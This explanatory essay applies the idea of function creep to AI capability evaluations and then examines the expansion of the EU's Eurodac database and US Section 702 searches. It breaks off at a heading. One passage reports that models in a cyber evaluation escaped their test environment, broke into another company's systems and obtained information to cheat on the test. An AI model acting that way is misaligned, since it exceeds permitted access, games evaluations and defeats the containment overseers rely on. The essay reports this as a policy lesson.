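# Function creep in AI capability evaluation and how to contain it

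## What function creep is and what a capability evaluation produces

Function creep is the expansion of a system's use beyond its original purpose. For example, an employer installs gates to control who enters a site and later uses the gate records to check who came in late. Most writing on function creep concerns surveillance and personal data, but the idea may also apply to the capability evaluation programmes that governments and AI companies have been building since about 2023. A capability evaluation tests what a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, can do in a dangerous field such as cyberattack, biology or chemistry.

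People usually run a capability evaluation to decide whether a model is safe to release and what safeguards it needs, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Others can find uses for the same work. A finding that a model is good at breaking into networks interests armed forces and intelligence services as well as safety staff, and may also interest competitors and regulators. Whether these secondary uses are a problem depends partly on what function creep is.

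### Change that nobody debates as a whole

*The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines a term that hundreds of publications a year were using and none had examined. It describes function creep as "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The proper activity is the job the system ought to do, and a change is transformative when it alters the kind of job. For example, an employer that adds entry gates at a second entrance is still using them for the same kind of job, but using the gate records in a disciplinary hearing is a different kind. The change is imperceptible when people mistake it for more of the same, and contestable because they would have had grounds to dispute it if they had noticed.

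Ordinary innovation also changes what systems do, but Koops distinguishes function creep by its lack of acknowledgement. Creep worries people partly because of the new function itself, and partly because nobody has acknowledged it as a qualitative change that calls for discussion. On this account, an agency that announces a new use and wins a vote on it has innovated, even if critics dislike the result.

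*Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks*, a 2022 Verfassungsblog article by the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi, traces the pattern through four decades of Swedish surveillance law. In the early 1970s Sweden allowed phone tapping of foreigners whom it wanted to deport as members of terrorist organisations but could not safely send home, usually three people a year at most. Official inquiries in 1988 and 1989 rejected widening the power. In 2007 a new act gave the security service a much broader mandate for preventive surveillance, and the government defended it by citing the old deportation rules as precedent. In 2012 another act gave law enforcement access to stored phone and location records based on how useful the records might be, with no set level of suspicion. Until 2019 the agencies authorised their own requests.

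All of these were public acts with published reasons, so "undebated" must refer to the expansion as a whole, from a handful of deportees to the phone records of the general public.

Many secondary uses do good, however. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz argues that people build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, and that it makes little sense to treat repurposing as an aberration. One of Kornweitz's examples is a medical algorithm that gave patients risk scores, using past health costs as a proxy for health needs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores by race, a use the makers had not built in, and found that black patients got lower scores than equally sick white patients because less money was spent on their care. Rules on secondary use should allow studies like this one, and European data protection law leaves room for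 them. As *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) explains, whoever collects personal data must specify the purpose at the outset and keep later uses compatible with it, but consent or scientific research can justify going further.

Kornweitz is right about repurposing, but Koops's objection mostly holds, because it concerns new uses that nobody admits are new, and Obermeyer's team published theirs in *Science*. Koops's remedy, as Kornweitz reports it, is to reassess a system regularly and, if its function has shifted, either justify the shift openly or rein it in. A fairly practical test for any case is therefore whether someone announced the new use as new and whether anyone could refuse it.

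### How a capability evaluation runs

Two technical guides describe capability evaluation in some detail. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group of government testing bodies.

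A capability evaluation starts with a threat model, an account of who might do what harm and how. Developers write it with specialists, such as biologists who know where a novice trying to make a pathogen would get stuck. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno wants testers to specify the harmful outcome, the actor, what that actor already has, and the obstacle that a model would remove. For example, a model that can explain uranium enrichment does little for a novice who has no centrifuges, but it may do a good deal for a state that has them. The government network tells testers to decide first why they are testing, because the purpose "shapes every decision that follows", including scoring and reporting. A score produced for one purpose may therefore be a poor guide for another, even when people reuse it in good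 faith.

The next step is to choose the tasks. The cheapest option is to run the new model on standard question sets and compare it with an older model that proved safe enough to release. A more demanding option is to test for a specific bottleneck, such as the ability to talk a beginner through laboratory work. The most expensive is a simulation in which novices attempt a long stretch of the harmful process, some with the model and some without. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each in chemistry and biology, with human expert baselines of 48% and 38%, respectively. The institute keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse.

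Testers also need evaluation access, or access to the model itself, often before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide this access into three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each word of its output. White-box access gives full access, including the ability to retrain the model. Even a black-box tester may get a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse requests, because refusals hide what a model could do. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use such a version to help with a cyberattack.

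Then testers try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes techniques that include prompts that encourage planning, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. According to the institute, these techniques can improve a model's performance as much as training it with five to twenty times the computing power. Without elicitation, a test may badly understate what a skilled attacker could get out of the model. The government network also wants testers to record each adjustment, the reason for it and its effect, which is good scientific practice but also produces something close to a manual for making the model as dangerous as it can be.

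Scores come from repeated runs, normally ten per task at the UK institute, and another language model often does the marking. A score can show less than it appears to. In one UK study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Musheno compares this with a 153-participant laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, in which AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage work. Both findings can be true, but quoting the 4.7 without its context can make those models sound much more dangerous than the laboratory trial suggests.

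Developers then compare the score with a threshold. Many publish safety frameworks naming capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without enough safeguards, but a threshold described in words has to be made measurable. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) does this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model exceeds the threshold only if it helps non-experts, the help extends to reliable production and deployment of a weapon, and the improvement is statistically significant and large enough to matter. Experts judge the improvement by grading attack plans written with and without the model.

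Finally, someone makes a decision based on the result. The developer can treat the risk as acceptably low, even before adding safeguards, if the result is below the threshold. Otherwise, the developer may add safeguards, test further or hold the model back. People also want these reports for decisions other than release. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft guide from the US standards agency in January 2026, lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the reports' users, so in this case at least, the wider use is stated from the start.

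### Four things that others can reuse

The test, the access, the result and the institution all outlast the decision, and people can use each for a new purpose. The examples that follow are invented.

The test itself consists of the threat model and the tasks. Suppose a safety institute writes 200 hacking tasks to identify models that are too dangerous to release, and a defence ministry later uses the same tasks to choose which model to buy. The ministry would then favour models with high scores, which the institute treated as a warning.

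Function creep in access can happen simply because nobody closes an account. Suppose a tester gets a version of a model without refusals for a two-week biology study, and in week five a colleague borrows the login to write code for a break-in. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls access that outlasts its authorised period "access persistence" and lists weaponisation among the possible outcomes of the risks it maps.

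An evaluation result consists of a score and the threshold used to interpret it. Suppose a tester tells a developer in confidence that a model has crossed a threshold for cyberattack capability, so that the developer can add safeguards. A competition authority then obtains the finding and cites it as a reason to block the developer's merger. The finding may be accurate, but the tester produced it to inform decisions about safeguards, not to assess a merger.

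The institution consists of the staff, the secure rooms and the agreements with developers. A government laboratory might test models under voluntary agreements and publish the science, until a minister gives it the job of licensing models. The tests would be the same and no data would have moved, but every developer that signed up would now be dealing with a regulator. Institutions of this kind do shift. The government network was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its US member has also changed its name.

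Koops wrote about data-processing systems, so applying the concept to an institution stretches it, but a case Kornweitz describes suggests that this is reasonable. The UN World Food Programme kept biometric records of people receiving food aid. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, a US data company with ties to intelligence agencies, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to the Americans and punish them. The programme said Palantir had no access to the personal records, but the prospect of a second use still alarmed people on whom the system depended.

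### Six kinds of limit

Lawmakers and designers have tried various ways of holding a system to its purpose. Six recur often enough to need fixed names.

| Limit | What it is | What it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause | A legal provision that lists the permitted purposes | New uses that no lawmaker has approved |
| Use bar | A rule that forbids a named use, even by someone who lawfully holds the data | The use that contributors fear most, such as evidence in court or enforcement by a regulator |
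| Access rule | A rule on who may search or receive the data, and whose approval they need | Casual searches, and agencies that approve their own requests |
| Technical limit | A design that makes a second use impossible or costly, for instance because nobody collects the data centrally | Uses that a later government might order or permit |
| Sunset clause | A date on which a power or protection ends unless the legislature renews it | Expansion that continues because nobody has to vote on it |
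| Outside audit | Checks by an independent body on how people actually use the system | Quiet breaches of the other limits |

Purpose clauses are hard to word. *Data Repurposing through Compatibility* (2023) cites online advertising, where one purpose presented to users is to "store and/or access information on a device", which excludes almost nothing. A very specific purpose, however, might rule out every later use as incompatible, including useful ones. Kornweitz adds that law enforcement and intelligence agencies often have mandates broad enough to override purpose limits. A use bar avoids some of these problems by naming the one prohibited use.

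Limits can also weaken over time, as they did in Sweden. In 2008 the country's signals intelligence agency gained the power to tap cables crossing the border. The police and the security service could receive its reports but could not direct the collection. In 2013 they gained the power to direct it, on the condition that they not receive intelligence on matters under criminal investigation. The government later found this limit on access impractical, and in 2019 a limit on use replaced it. The two bodies may now receive the intelligence but may not use it in criminal investigations. Naarttijärvi calls such changes "safeguard rollbacks" and distinguishes them from function creep because the protections weaken while the purpose of the surveillance stays largely the same. That distinction may not reassure people who relied on the original promise. Rollbacks also attract less attention than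 creep because they are technical.

Proposals for AI testing already include counterparts to some of these limits. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that disable themselves (a technical limit), access limited to what each evaluator's role requires (an access rule), and logs of who did what, which an outside auditor could read. Technical limits can fail. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. This was a containment failure rather than function creep, but it is a reason not to rely on a sealed test environment alone.

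### Choosing and comparing the cases

The older cases in the following sections are police, intelligence, inspection and safety-reporting systems, and the AI cases date from 2025 onwards. In every case, the original purpose is on public record and someone later wanted a different use, whether or not they got it. Some cases are included because a limit held, since readers could learn little about what works from failures alone. The cases are not a random sample, and creep that nobody noticed leaves no record, so they can show how limits hold or fail, but not how often.

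The two groups also differ in whose interests are at stake. A database of people puts at risk the people in it, such as asylum seekers or drivers, who often had little say in the matter, whereas a test of a model mainly puts at risk the developer's secrets and business, as well as public safety. A large company can bargain over terms, hire lawyers, and often decline to take part, since many outside assessments are voluntary. The public may also want some secondary uses, since few people would support a rule that kept a regulator from acting on a test showing that a model is dangerous.

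Arguments from privacy and consent therefore carry over only weakly to AI testing. An argument from cooperation carries over better, because a developer that expects to be penalised for its candour has a reason to give testers less access and information, and the resulting gaps in testing would affect everyone.

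## Eurodac: asylum fingerprints opened to the police

Eurodac is the European Union's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, in operation since 2003. Under the Dublin Convention of 1990, one state is responsible for each asylum claim, so officials need to know whether someone applying in Germany has already applied in Italy, for example. German officials take the applicant's fingerprints and send them to a central system, which compares them with prints from other states and reports any match, known as a hit. In 2025 the system found 210,471 hits between asylum claims in different countries, according to *Eurodac Annual Statistics 2025* by eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large migration and border databases.

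The police gained access in 2015, and in June 2026 a new law made Eurodac a tool for migration control in general. The EU made each change through its lawmaking procedure and the texts are public, so Eurodac is a good test of whether function creep can happen in the open.

### From one purpose to ten

*Council Regulation (EC) No 2725/2000* (2000) gave Eurodac one purpose, to help apply the Dublin Convention. *Regulation (EU) No 603/2013* (2013) kept that purpose and also let national police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, search the database. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024) replaced that law and lists ten purposes.

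| | 2000 | 2013 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Deciding which state handles an asylum claim | The same, plus police searches | Ten purposes, including control of irregular immigration, child protection, police searches, visa and travel-permit checks, and statistics |
| People on record | Asylum applicants and people caught crossing the external border irregularly, from age 14 | The same | From age 6; also people found staying illegally, resettled refugees and, from 2029, people under temporary protection |
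| Data held | Fingerprints, sex, reference number, places and dates | The same, plus dates of transfer and departure | Adds name, nationality, date and place of birth, facial image, copy of an identity document and any security flag |
| Retention | 10 years for applicants, 2 years for border crossers | 10 years and 18 months | 10 years for applicants, 5 years for border crossers and people staying illegally |
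| Who may search | Asylum and immigration authorities | Also designated police units and Europol | Also visa authorities and the national units that issue travel permits |
| Recognised refugees' data | Blocked for everyone | Open to police for 3 years, then blocked to them | Open to police until erased |

Until the 2024 law, Eurodac held no names. This was a technical limit on police use, because an officer who had a suspect's name but no fingerprints could not search the database. The new law adds names and document numbers to the records and lets police search by them.

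The rules for people found staying illegally changed just as much. Under the 2000 regulation, a state could compare their fingerprints with those of asylum applicants, but the central unit had to erase the submitted prints immediately afterwards. States sent 283,879 sets of prints for such comparisons in 2025. Under the 2024 law, Eurodac keeps these records for five years, so the same number of submissions would add more than a quarter of a million records a year.

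The last row of the table, on recognised refugees, shows the steadiest expansion of police access. In 2000 the Council decided that a person's record should be closed once they were recognised as a refugee, at least until a review planned for five years after the system's launch. In 2013 lawmakers gave the police three years of access to these records, and in 2024 they removed the time limit. In eu-LISA's figures for 2025, 1,626,241 of the 7.1 million data sets in the system are listed as blocked to the police.

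### Reasons and objections

The European Parliament had the least control over the first Eurodac law, on which it had only a right to be consulted. Its civil liberties committee approved a report criticising the Council's version. According to *Eurodac fingerprints database*, a legislative history by the civil liberties group Statewatch, the full Parliament then amended only the section on implementation. The Council adopted the regulation by written procedure in December 2000.

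In 2013 the main argument for giving police access to Eurodac was that it would help them fight terrorism and serious crime. If a fingerprint is the only evidence at a murder scene and the killer is an asylum applicant with no criminal record, police databases will have no match, and Eurodac may have the only one. The European Commission had accepted this argument in 2005, but warned that because people in Eurodac have clean criminal records, the threshold for searching it must "always be significantly higher" than for a criminal database. EMN Belgium (2013), the Belgian branch of an EU migration information network, also described the new access as limited, with a "single purpose" and "very strict conditions".

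The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's independent privacy watchdog, objected in 2012 that the Commission had not produced solid evidence that the police needed the data. Police access also raised a concern about discrimination, because police can use a crime-scene print to trace an asylum seeker with no criminal record but usually cannot trace a citizen with no record that way. Lawmakers responded by requiring regular evaluations, which had to cover whether police access had led to indirect discrimination against applicants.

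The third law began as a Commission proposal in 2016. Its recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2016)272*, cite the previous year's refugee and migration crisis. National authorities were struggling to identify people they wanted to deport, and a stored copy of a passport makes it easier to obtain travel documents. Lawmakers justified fingerprinting younger children partly as a way to trace missing children and reunite families. In the proposal's explanatory memorandum, the Commission credited the 2013 law with having "enhanced the functioning" of Eurodac. Police access, which the Commission had hedged with warnings in 2005, was by then an established part of the system.

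The Supervisor gave two more opinions, in September 2016 and November 2020. In the first, the Supervisor raised concerns about purpose limitation and asked for an assessment of whether authorities needed the facial images.

One of the new uses also weakens an important safeguard for refugees. The 2013 law barred states from passing Eurodac data to countries outside the system, to protect the right to asylum. The 2024 law keeps the ban but makes an exception for returns. A state may now give a person's data to another country to identify that person and obtain travel documents, if the state that entered the data agrees. The state sharing the data may not disclose that the person applied for asylum, but a government that receives such a request from an EU state may well guess that they did.

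### What the police must do before they search

Under the 2013 law, police could search Eurodac only after searches of their national fingerprint databases, those of the other member states, and the Visa Information System, which holds data on visa applicants, had failed to identify the person. They could skip the other states' databases if they had good reason to expect no match there.

The unit then had to show that the search concerned terrorism or a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The search also had to relate to a specific case, with reasonable grounds to think it would substantially help. In practice, this ruled out routinely running every unsolved fingerprint through the database.

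A verifying authority checked the request before it went to Eurodac. The law required this authority to act independently and to take no instructions from the investigators about the outcome. However, it had to be a law enforcement body, and it could belong to the same organisation as the unit making the request. In an urgent case, it could send the request first and check the conditions afterwards. If the search proved unjustified, the police had to erase what they had received. This is a real check, but weaker than approval by a judge or an outside regulator.

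The 2024 law keeps this structure but relaxes several of its parts:

- Police must still check national and other states' fingerprint databases, but a match there no longer prevents them from searching Eurodac as well.
- The check of the Visa Information System is now optional.
- Europol has its own access point, where it previously had to send its requests through a member state's.
- The 2013 law excluded units that work only on national security intelligence. The corresponding article of the 2024 law has no such sentence, although the authorities that states designate must still be responsible for dealing with terrorism or serious crime.

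Lawmakers added some protection for children. Police may use the data of a child under 14 against that child only if they have additional grounds to consider it necessary. But Parliament and the Council said they wanted police to have "broader and simpler access" overall. The same regulation repeats the Commission's 2005 warning that the threshold for access must always be much higher than for criminal databases.

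### Few searches, and two explanations

The police have used Eurodac very little. eu-LISA has counted their searches since July 2015, when the access began.

| Year | National police | Europol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (from July) | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| 2016 | 326 | 0 | 326 |
| 2017 | 550 | 114 | 664 |
| 2018 | 296 | 10 | 306 |
| 2019 | 449 | 0 | 449 |
| 2020 | 206 | 2 | 208 |
| 2021 | 446 | 20 | 466 |
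| 2022 | 1,491 | 53 | 1,544 |
| 2023 | 1,592 | 517 | 2,109 |
| 2024 | 858 | 1,129 | 1,987 |
| 2025 | 362 | 741 | 1,103 |

This adds up to 9,257 searches in about ten and a half years. In 2025, such searches made up less than 0.1% of the system's traffic.

One explanation is that the conditions worked. Investigators had to exhaust other databases and persuade a verifying authority, so they searched Eurodac only as a last resort in serious cases. The other explanation is that the police never had much need for Eurodac, as the Supervisor had suspected.

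The figures suggest, but don't prove, that the conditions don't fully explain how much police used Eurodac. The total more than quadrupled between 2021 and 2023 and then fell by almost half by 2025, all under the same law. Use also varied widely between countries. In 2025, Germany and Austria made 323 of the 362 national searches, France made eight, and Italy and Spain made none. If most police forces badly needed these fingerprints, more of them would probably have asked for them. But part of the gap may be technical, because a state could not search Eurodac until it had connected to the other states' fingerprint systems.

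The number of hits is not much help either. National police searches produced 35 hits in 2025, but 16 came from six Hungarian searches, since one person can have several records. A hit also doesn't show whether the police would have identified the person anyway. The most useful figure would be the number of cases that Eurodac solved and other databases could not. The 2024 law requires states and Europol to report every two years on the number and type of cases that ended in a successful identification, which is fairly close to that figure.

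The low totals are not very reassuring, for two reasons. First, the number of searches understates how many people the access affects, because each search with a crime-scene fingerprint compares it with the millions of records open to the police. Of Europol's 741 searches in 2025, 615 were of this kind. Second, lawmakers loosened the conditions for access despite the low use, which they could have treated as a reason to ask whether the police needed access at all. In the 2024 regulation, they justified simpler access by citing complicated cross-border cases and suspects with several identities, and did not mention how rarely the police had used their existing access.

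### Links to other databases

The 2024 law also connects Eurodac to the EU's interoperability system, which lawmakers created in 2019 so that databases built for different purposes could work together. A common identity repository holds names, travel document details and biometric data from several databases, but keeps each database's records logically separate. A shared matching service compares fingerprints and faces across them, and a search portal sends one query to many databases at once. Much of Eurodac's data on a person is now in the common repository, and the rest, such as the history of an asylum claim, stays in Eurodac's own central system.

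Two of the links are to systems for travellers: the Visa Information System and ETIAS, a scheme of travel permits for visitors who do not need a visa. Suppose a country rejects a woman's asylum claim and deports her, and three years later she applies for a visa to attend her sister's wedding. The visa system automatically queries Eurodac, and a visa officer may read her record to check the match and decide on her application. The officer would then be using fingerprints that the first country took to determine which country should examine her asylum claim.

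The links also change police access. Under the interoperability rules, an officer trying to identify someone can consult the common repository, which shows whether Eurodac holds data on that person. If it does, the officer may request a Eurodac search without first checking national databases or those of other states, though the other conditions still apply. Even without that search, the officer learns from a positive answer that the person has probably applied for asylum or come to the attention of the immigration authorities.

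Links to other systems can change what Eurodac is used for without an amendment to the Eurodac regulation. The 2024 regulation allows the use of Eurodac data only for the purposes set out in it and in six other laws, including those governing the visa system, ETIAS and the common repository. If lawmakers later gave ETIAS a new task, Eurodac data could end up serving that task too. A member of parliament voting on a change to travel permits may not realise that it also affects the fingerprints of asylum seekers. So far, lawmakers have been fairly open about these links, since they listed support for ETIAS and the visa system among Eurodac's ten purposes.

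### The new law since June 2026

The 2024 regulation has applied since 12 June 2026, but the change is happening in stages. The *Eurodac Annual Report 2024* sets out eu-LISA's plan to launch the new system on that date with a web interface that offers every function. A small group of states that produce two thirds of the traffic wanted to connect directly from their own systems. They were to start with a limited version of that connection, alongside the web interface, and could move to the full version from 12 December 2026.

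Authorities already have to collect facial images, including those of six-year-olds, but Eurodac does not yet compare them. eu-LISA has until June 2027 to study whether facial recognition software is reliable enough, and the regulation requires its introduction within a year after the study ends. By then the database will hold many faces, and a finding that the software works badly on children would come after their images were already stored.

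It is too early to judge whether the looser conditions have increased police searches, because yearly counts under the new rules are not due until the end of 2026. The new law requires monthly statistics on police requests and hits, instead of quarterly ones as before, so any sharp rise should be easy to spot.

### Whether an open vote makes it something else

Defenders of Eurodac can point out that its expansions in 2013 and 2024 were made openly. They had better democratic credentials than the original database, because the Parliament and the Council both had to agree to them. In 2013 the two institutions described police access as "a change of the original purpose" and acknowledged that it interfered with people's privacy. Koops's definition requires a change that people fail to notice, but lawmakers stated this one in the text. They could also see the expansion as a whole in 2024, because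 the first article of that year's regulation lists all ten purposes.

This defence is convincing for 2013. Critics could reasonably think police access was wrong, but they knew what was being proposed, and the Parliament could have refused it.

It is less convincing for 2024. The new text calls police access "a further development" of the original purpose, where the old law called it a change of that purpose. The looser search conditions are also hard to see, because a reader has to compare Article 20 of the old law with Article 33 of the new one to learn that a match in another database no longer rules out a Eurodac search. These changes resemble the safeguard rollbacks that Naarttijärvi found in Sweden.

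Openness towards lawmakers also does little to help the people in the database. Fingerprinting is compulsory, and a record can last ten years, so lawmakers can change the rules while the record is still on file. A man who gave his fingerprints in 2012 for a Dublin check could still have been in Eurodac when police searches began in 2015. Both later regulations require rules precise enough for people to "adjust their conduct", but he could not have adjusted his conduct in 2012 to a law that did not yet exist.

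The purpose clause did little to prevent these changes. All three laws allow the use of Eurodac data "only for the purposes" that they name, and they call for penalties for any other use. Such a clause can restrain officials, and there is no count of police searches before the law allowed them. But the legislature can add purposes to the list. The clause has also never covered copies of the fingerprints that a state keeps in its own national databases under its own law.

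Eurodac's purpose therefore drifted through successive legislation. Lawmakers made each change openly, but each time they started from the previous law and had to justify only the next addition. The 2024 regulation requires the Commission to review the whole system by June 2029, including whether the reasons for it still hold. But the regulation has no sunset clause, so if the Commission finds that they no longer hold and lawmakers do nothing, the police keep their access.

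## Section 702: foreign intelligence searched for information on Americans

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the emails, calls and messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. The agencies also pick up messages between those foreigners and Americans, and the FBI can search the stored messages for information about a particular American. The FBI counted about 3.4 million such searches in 2021 and 7,413 in 2025.

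Unlike Eurodac, Section 702 has had a sunset clause from the start, so Congress has had to vote on it every few years. In June 2026 Congress missed the deadline and the law lapsed, although the collection continues.

### Foreign targets and the Americans they write to

The government may target only non-Americans who are probably outside the United States and are likely to have or receive foreign intelligence. "American" here covers citizens, permanent residents, and many US companies and associations. Officials choose each target individually, and communications companies must hand over the messages sent to and from the target's email address or phone number. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, 20% more than in 2024 (*Annual Statistical Transparency Report*, 2026).

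The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a panel of federal judges whose rulings are secret when issued. Once a year it reviews a certification, rather than approving individual targets. The certification sets out the kinds of intelligence the agencies want and their rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching the messages.

Suppose a chemist in Ohio emails a supplier in Turkey who is a target. The agencies collect the chemist's emails to the supplier, which is called incidental collection. To target the chemist under the same act, the government would need an individual order, with probable cause to believe that the chemist was an agent of a foreign power. But an FBI agent can search a database for the chemist's name and read the emails to the supplier without a warrant. Officials call this kind of search a US person query.

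The FBI can search only the part of the collection it receives, which comes from targets relevant to its own full national security investigations. Those targets made up about 3% of all targets in 2025, or roughly 10,600.

### Searches on protesters and donors

Until 2024, an FBI agent needed a specific reason to expect that a search would find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, but many searches had no such basis. The best-known examples are in an April 2022 court opinion, which ODNI published with redactions in *Release of Documents Related to the 2021 FISA Section 702 Certification* (2023).

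One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the theory that foreigners were trying to influence it. The Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough ties to foreign influence to justify a search. The FBI also searched for 133 people arrested during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd in 2020. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, staff ran more than 20,000 searches on people affiliated with groups suspected of involvement, according to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. The Justice Department later judged these searches unlikely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

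The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) also lists members of Congress, journalists and political commentators among the people whose information was searched for. The Brennan Center is an advocacy group that wants a warrant requirement.

### Whether the FBI broke its rules or changed the purpose

The FBI holds that such searches were always authorised, and that its staff therefore broke the rules on when to search but did not put the system to a new purpose. Before 2024, court-approved rules let the bureau search for both foreign intelligence and evidence of crime, because it is both an intelligence service and a police force. ODNI cites court opinions from 2009 and 2015 in support, and points out that a search collects no new data.

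Senior FBI officials blamed the violations on confusion among staff, and there is some evidence for this. EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022) summarises an inspector general's finding that FBI lawyers often disagreed with Justice Department lawyers over basic definitions.

The FBI is right that it had authority to search, but the rules had already added a second purpose to Section 702. Congress created the program to gather foreign intelligence from foreigners, and looking for evidence of ordinary crimes by Americans is a different purpose. The court approved that use in rulings that were secret at the time, so the public could not object. By Koops's definition, the permitted searches for evidence of crime were function creep at least as much as the forbidden searches on donors.

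In 2024 Congress banned searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, except to prevent death or serious injury or to meet a legal duty to preserve or disclose evidence. The FBI ran 1,081 searches under the legal-duty exception in 2025, up from 113 the year before. From 2023 to 2025 it reported opening no ordinary criminal investigations of Americans based on Section 702 data, so the ban probably did little to hinder its work.

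The same law also widened the system's purpose by adding international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence and letting agencies search the data to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States. In February 2025, the court rejected the first application to collect intelligence on drugs because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not spell out the stricter test for information about Americans. It approved an amended version in April.

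### What the FBI and Congress changed

The simplest remedy was to change the default. FBI databases used to include Section 702 data in a search unless the agent excluded it, so an agent running a routine check could search foreign intelligence by accident. In summer 2021, the FBI began requiring agents to opt in to searching Section 702 data.

Agents must also write down their reason before they search for information on an American. An auditor can then compare the reason with the search, and an agent with no good reason may decide not to search.

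A supervisor or lawyer also has to approve the search, and searches on elected officials or news organisations need approval from the FBI's deputy director. After the 2024 law, the FBI let only lawyers approve ordinary searches. According to the Justice Department's inspector general in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), the FBI later considered letting supervisors approve them too but decided against it for the time being. The inspector general noted that compliance had improved after the FBI limited approval to lawyers. However, all of these approvers work for the FBI, much as a Eurodac verifying authority can belong to the same organisation as the investigators.

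Justice Department lawyers outside the FBI must review every FBI search for information on an American within 180 days, and the FBI's own audit office also checks them all. Both groups of auditors work for the government. In a 2026 report, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, found that FBI auditing had become more thorough and that approval before searches had helped reduce violations.

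The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024 made these measures compulsory. Most were already FBI policy, but a later director could have dropped them. The law also requires annual training and discipline for staff who break the rules. When the FBI searches for information on a member of Congress, it must generally notify that member and congressional leaders.

### Reading the yearly counts

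The FBI's counting year runs from December to November, and its method changed with the 2022 figures.

| Year to end of November | All searches (old method) | Different search terms (new method) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 3.4 million | |
| 2022 | About 204,000 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | | 57,094 |
| 2024 | | 5,518 |
| 2025 | | 7,413 |

The old method counted every search, even if an agent searched for the same email address ten times, while the new one counts that address only once a year. This change alone cut the 2022 figure by about 40%, so comparing 3.4 million with 7,413 exaggerates the fall in searches.

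The 2021 figure was also unusual because about 1.9 million of that year's searches came from one investigation into foreign hackers' attempts to compromise critical infrastructure. Most of the people searched for in that investigation were potential victims. Excluding those 1.9 million searches, the total still fell by about 86%, to 204,000.

Some features of the new counting method raise the total. The FBI can run many searches at once in a "batch job", and if one of 50 search terms belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches for Americans. One person can also account for several terms, such as a name, a passport number and two email addresses.

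The fall between 2022 and 2024 is easier to interpret because the counting method stayed the same. The count halved in 2023, then dropped by 90% in the year the new law passed. ODNI credits technical and policy controls and greater caution among staff. The changes came too close together to separate their effects, but the biggest fall in absolute numbers came after the change of default and the other early reforms, which needed no new law.

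The count rose by 34% in 2025, the latest year with data. About half of that year's search terms concerned people under FBI investigation, and 786 were used in searches meant mainly to protect the person named.

### Searches that the log missed

The counts for 2024 and 2025 are also incomplete. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of an FBI tool called the Advanced Filter Function. According to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), agents could use it to pick out the communications of people in contact with a foreign target.

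For example, an agent looking at the Turkish supplier's messages could select the Ohio chemist and see only the chemist's messages. The Justice Department decided that this was a search, though the agent might regard it as sorting messages already on the screen. The FBI had not counted these searches, recorded reasons for them or obtained approval, and auditors had not reviewed them. The FBI switched the tool off in early 2025. The Brennan Center says the true number of searches in 2024 is probably unknowable.

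The problem seems to have continued. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court approved the programme for another year but objected to similar tools at several agencies. The opinion is still secret, so the public knows about it mainly from press reports, which the Brennan Center summarises. According to these reports, the FBI had another filter that bypassed the 2024 rules, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and the NSA and CIA had similar tools.

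This weakens the evidence that compliance has improved. The inspector general concluded in October 2025 that the FBI no longer seemed to be doing the "widespread noncompliant querying" of earlier years, as quoted in Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025). But the conclusion relied on oversight reports by the FBI and the Justice Department, which covered only the searches their reviewers knew about. Searches on donors and protesters probably did become rarer, because a filter works only on people already in contact with a target. Still, an audit of every logged search can miss a category of searches that the software does not log. A log of who used an AI model during testing would have the same weakness if staff could also reach the model through an unlogged route.

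### Where the courts stand on a warrant

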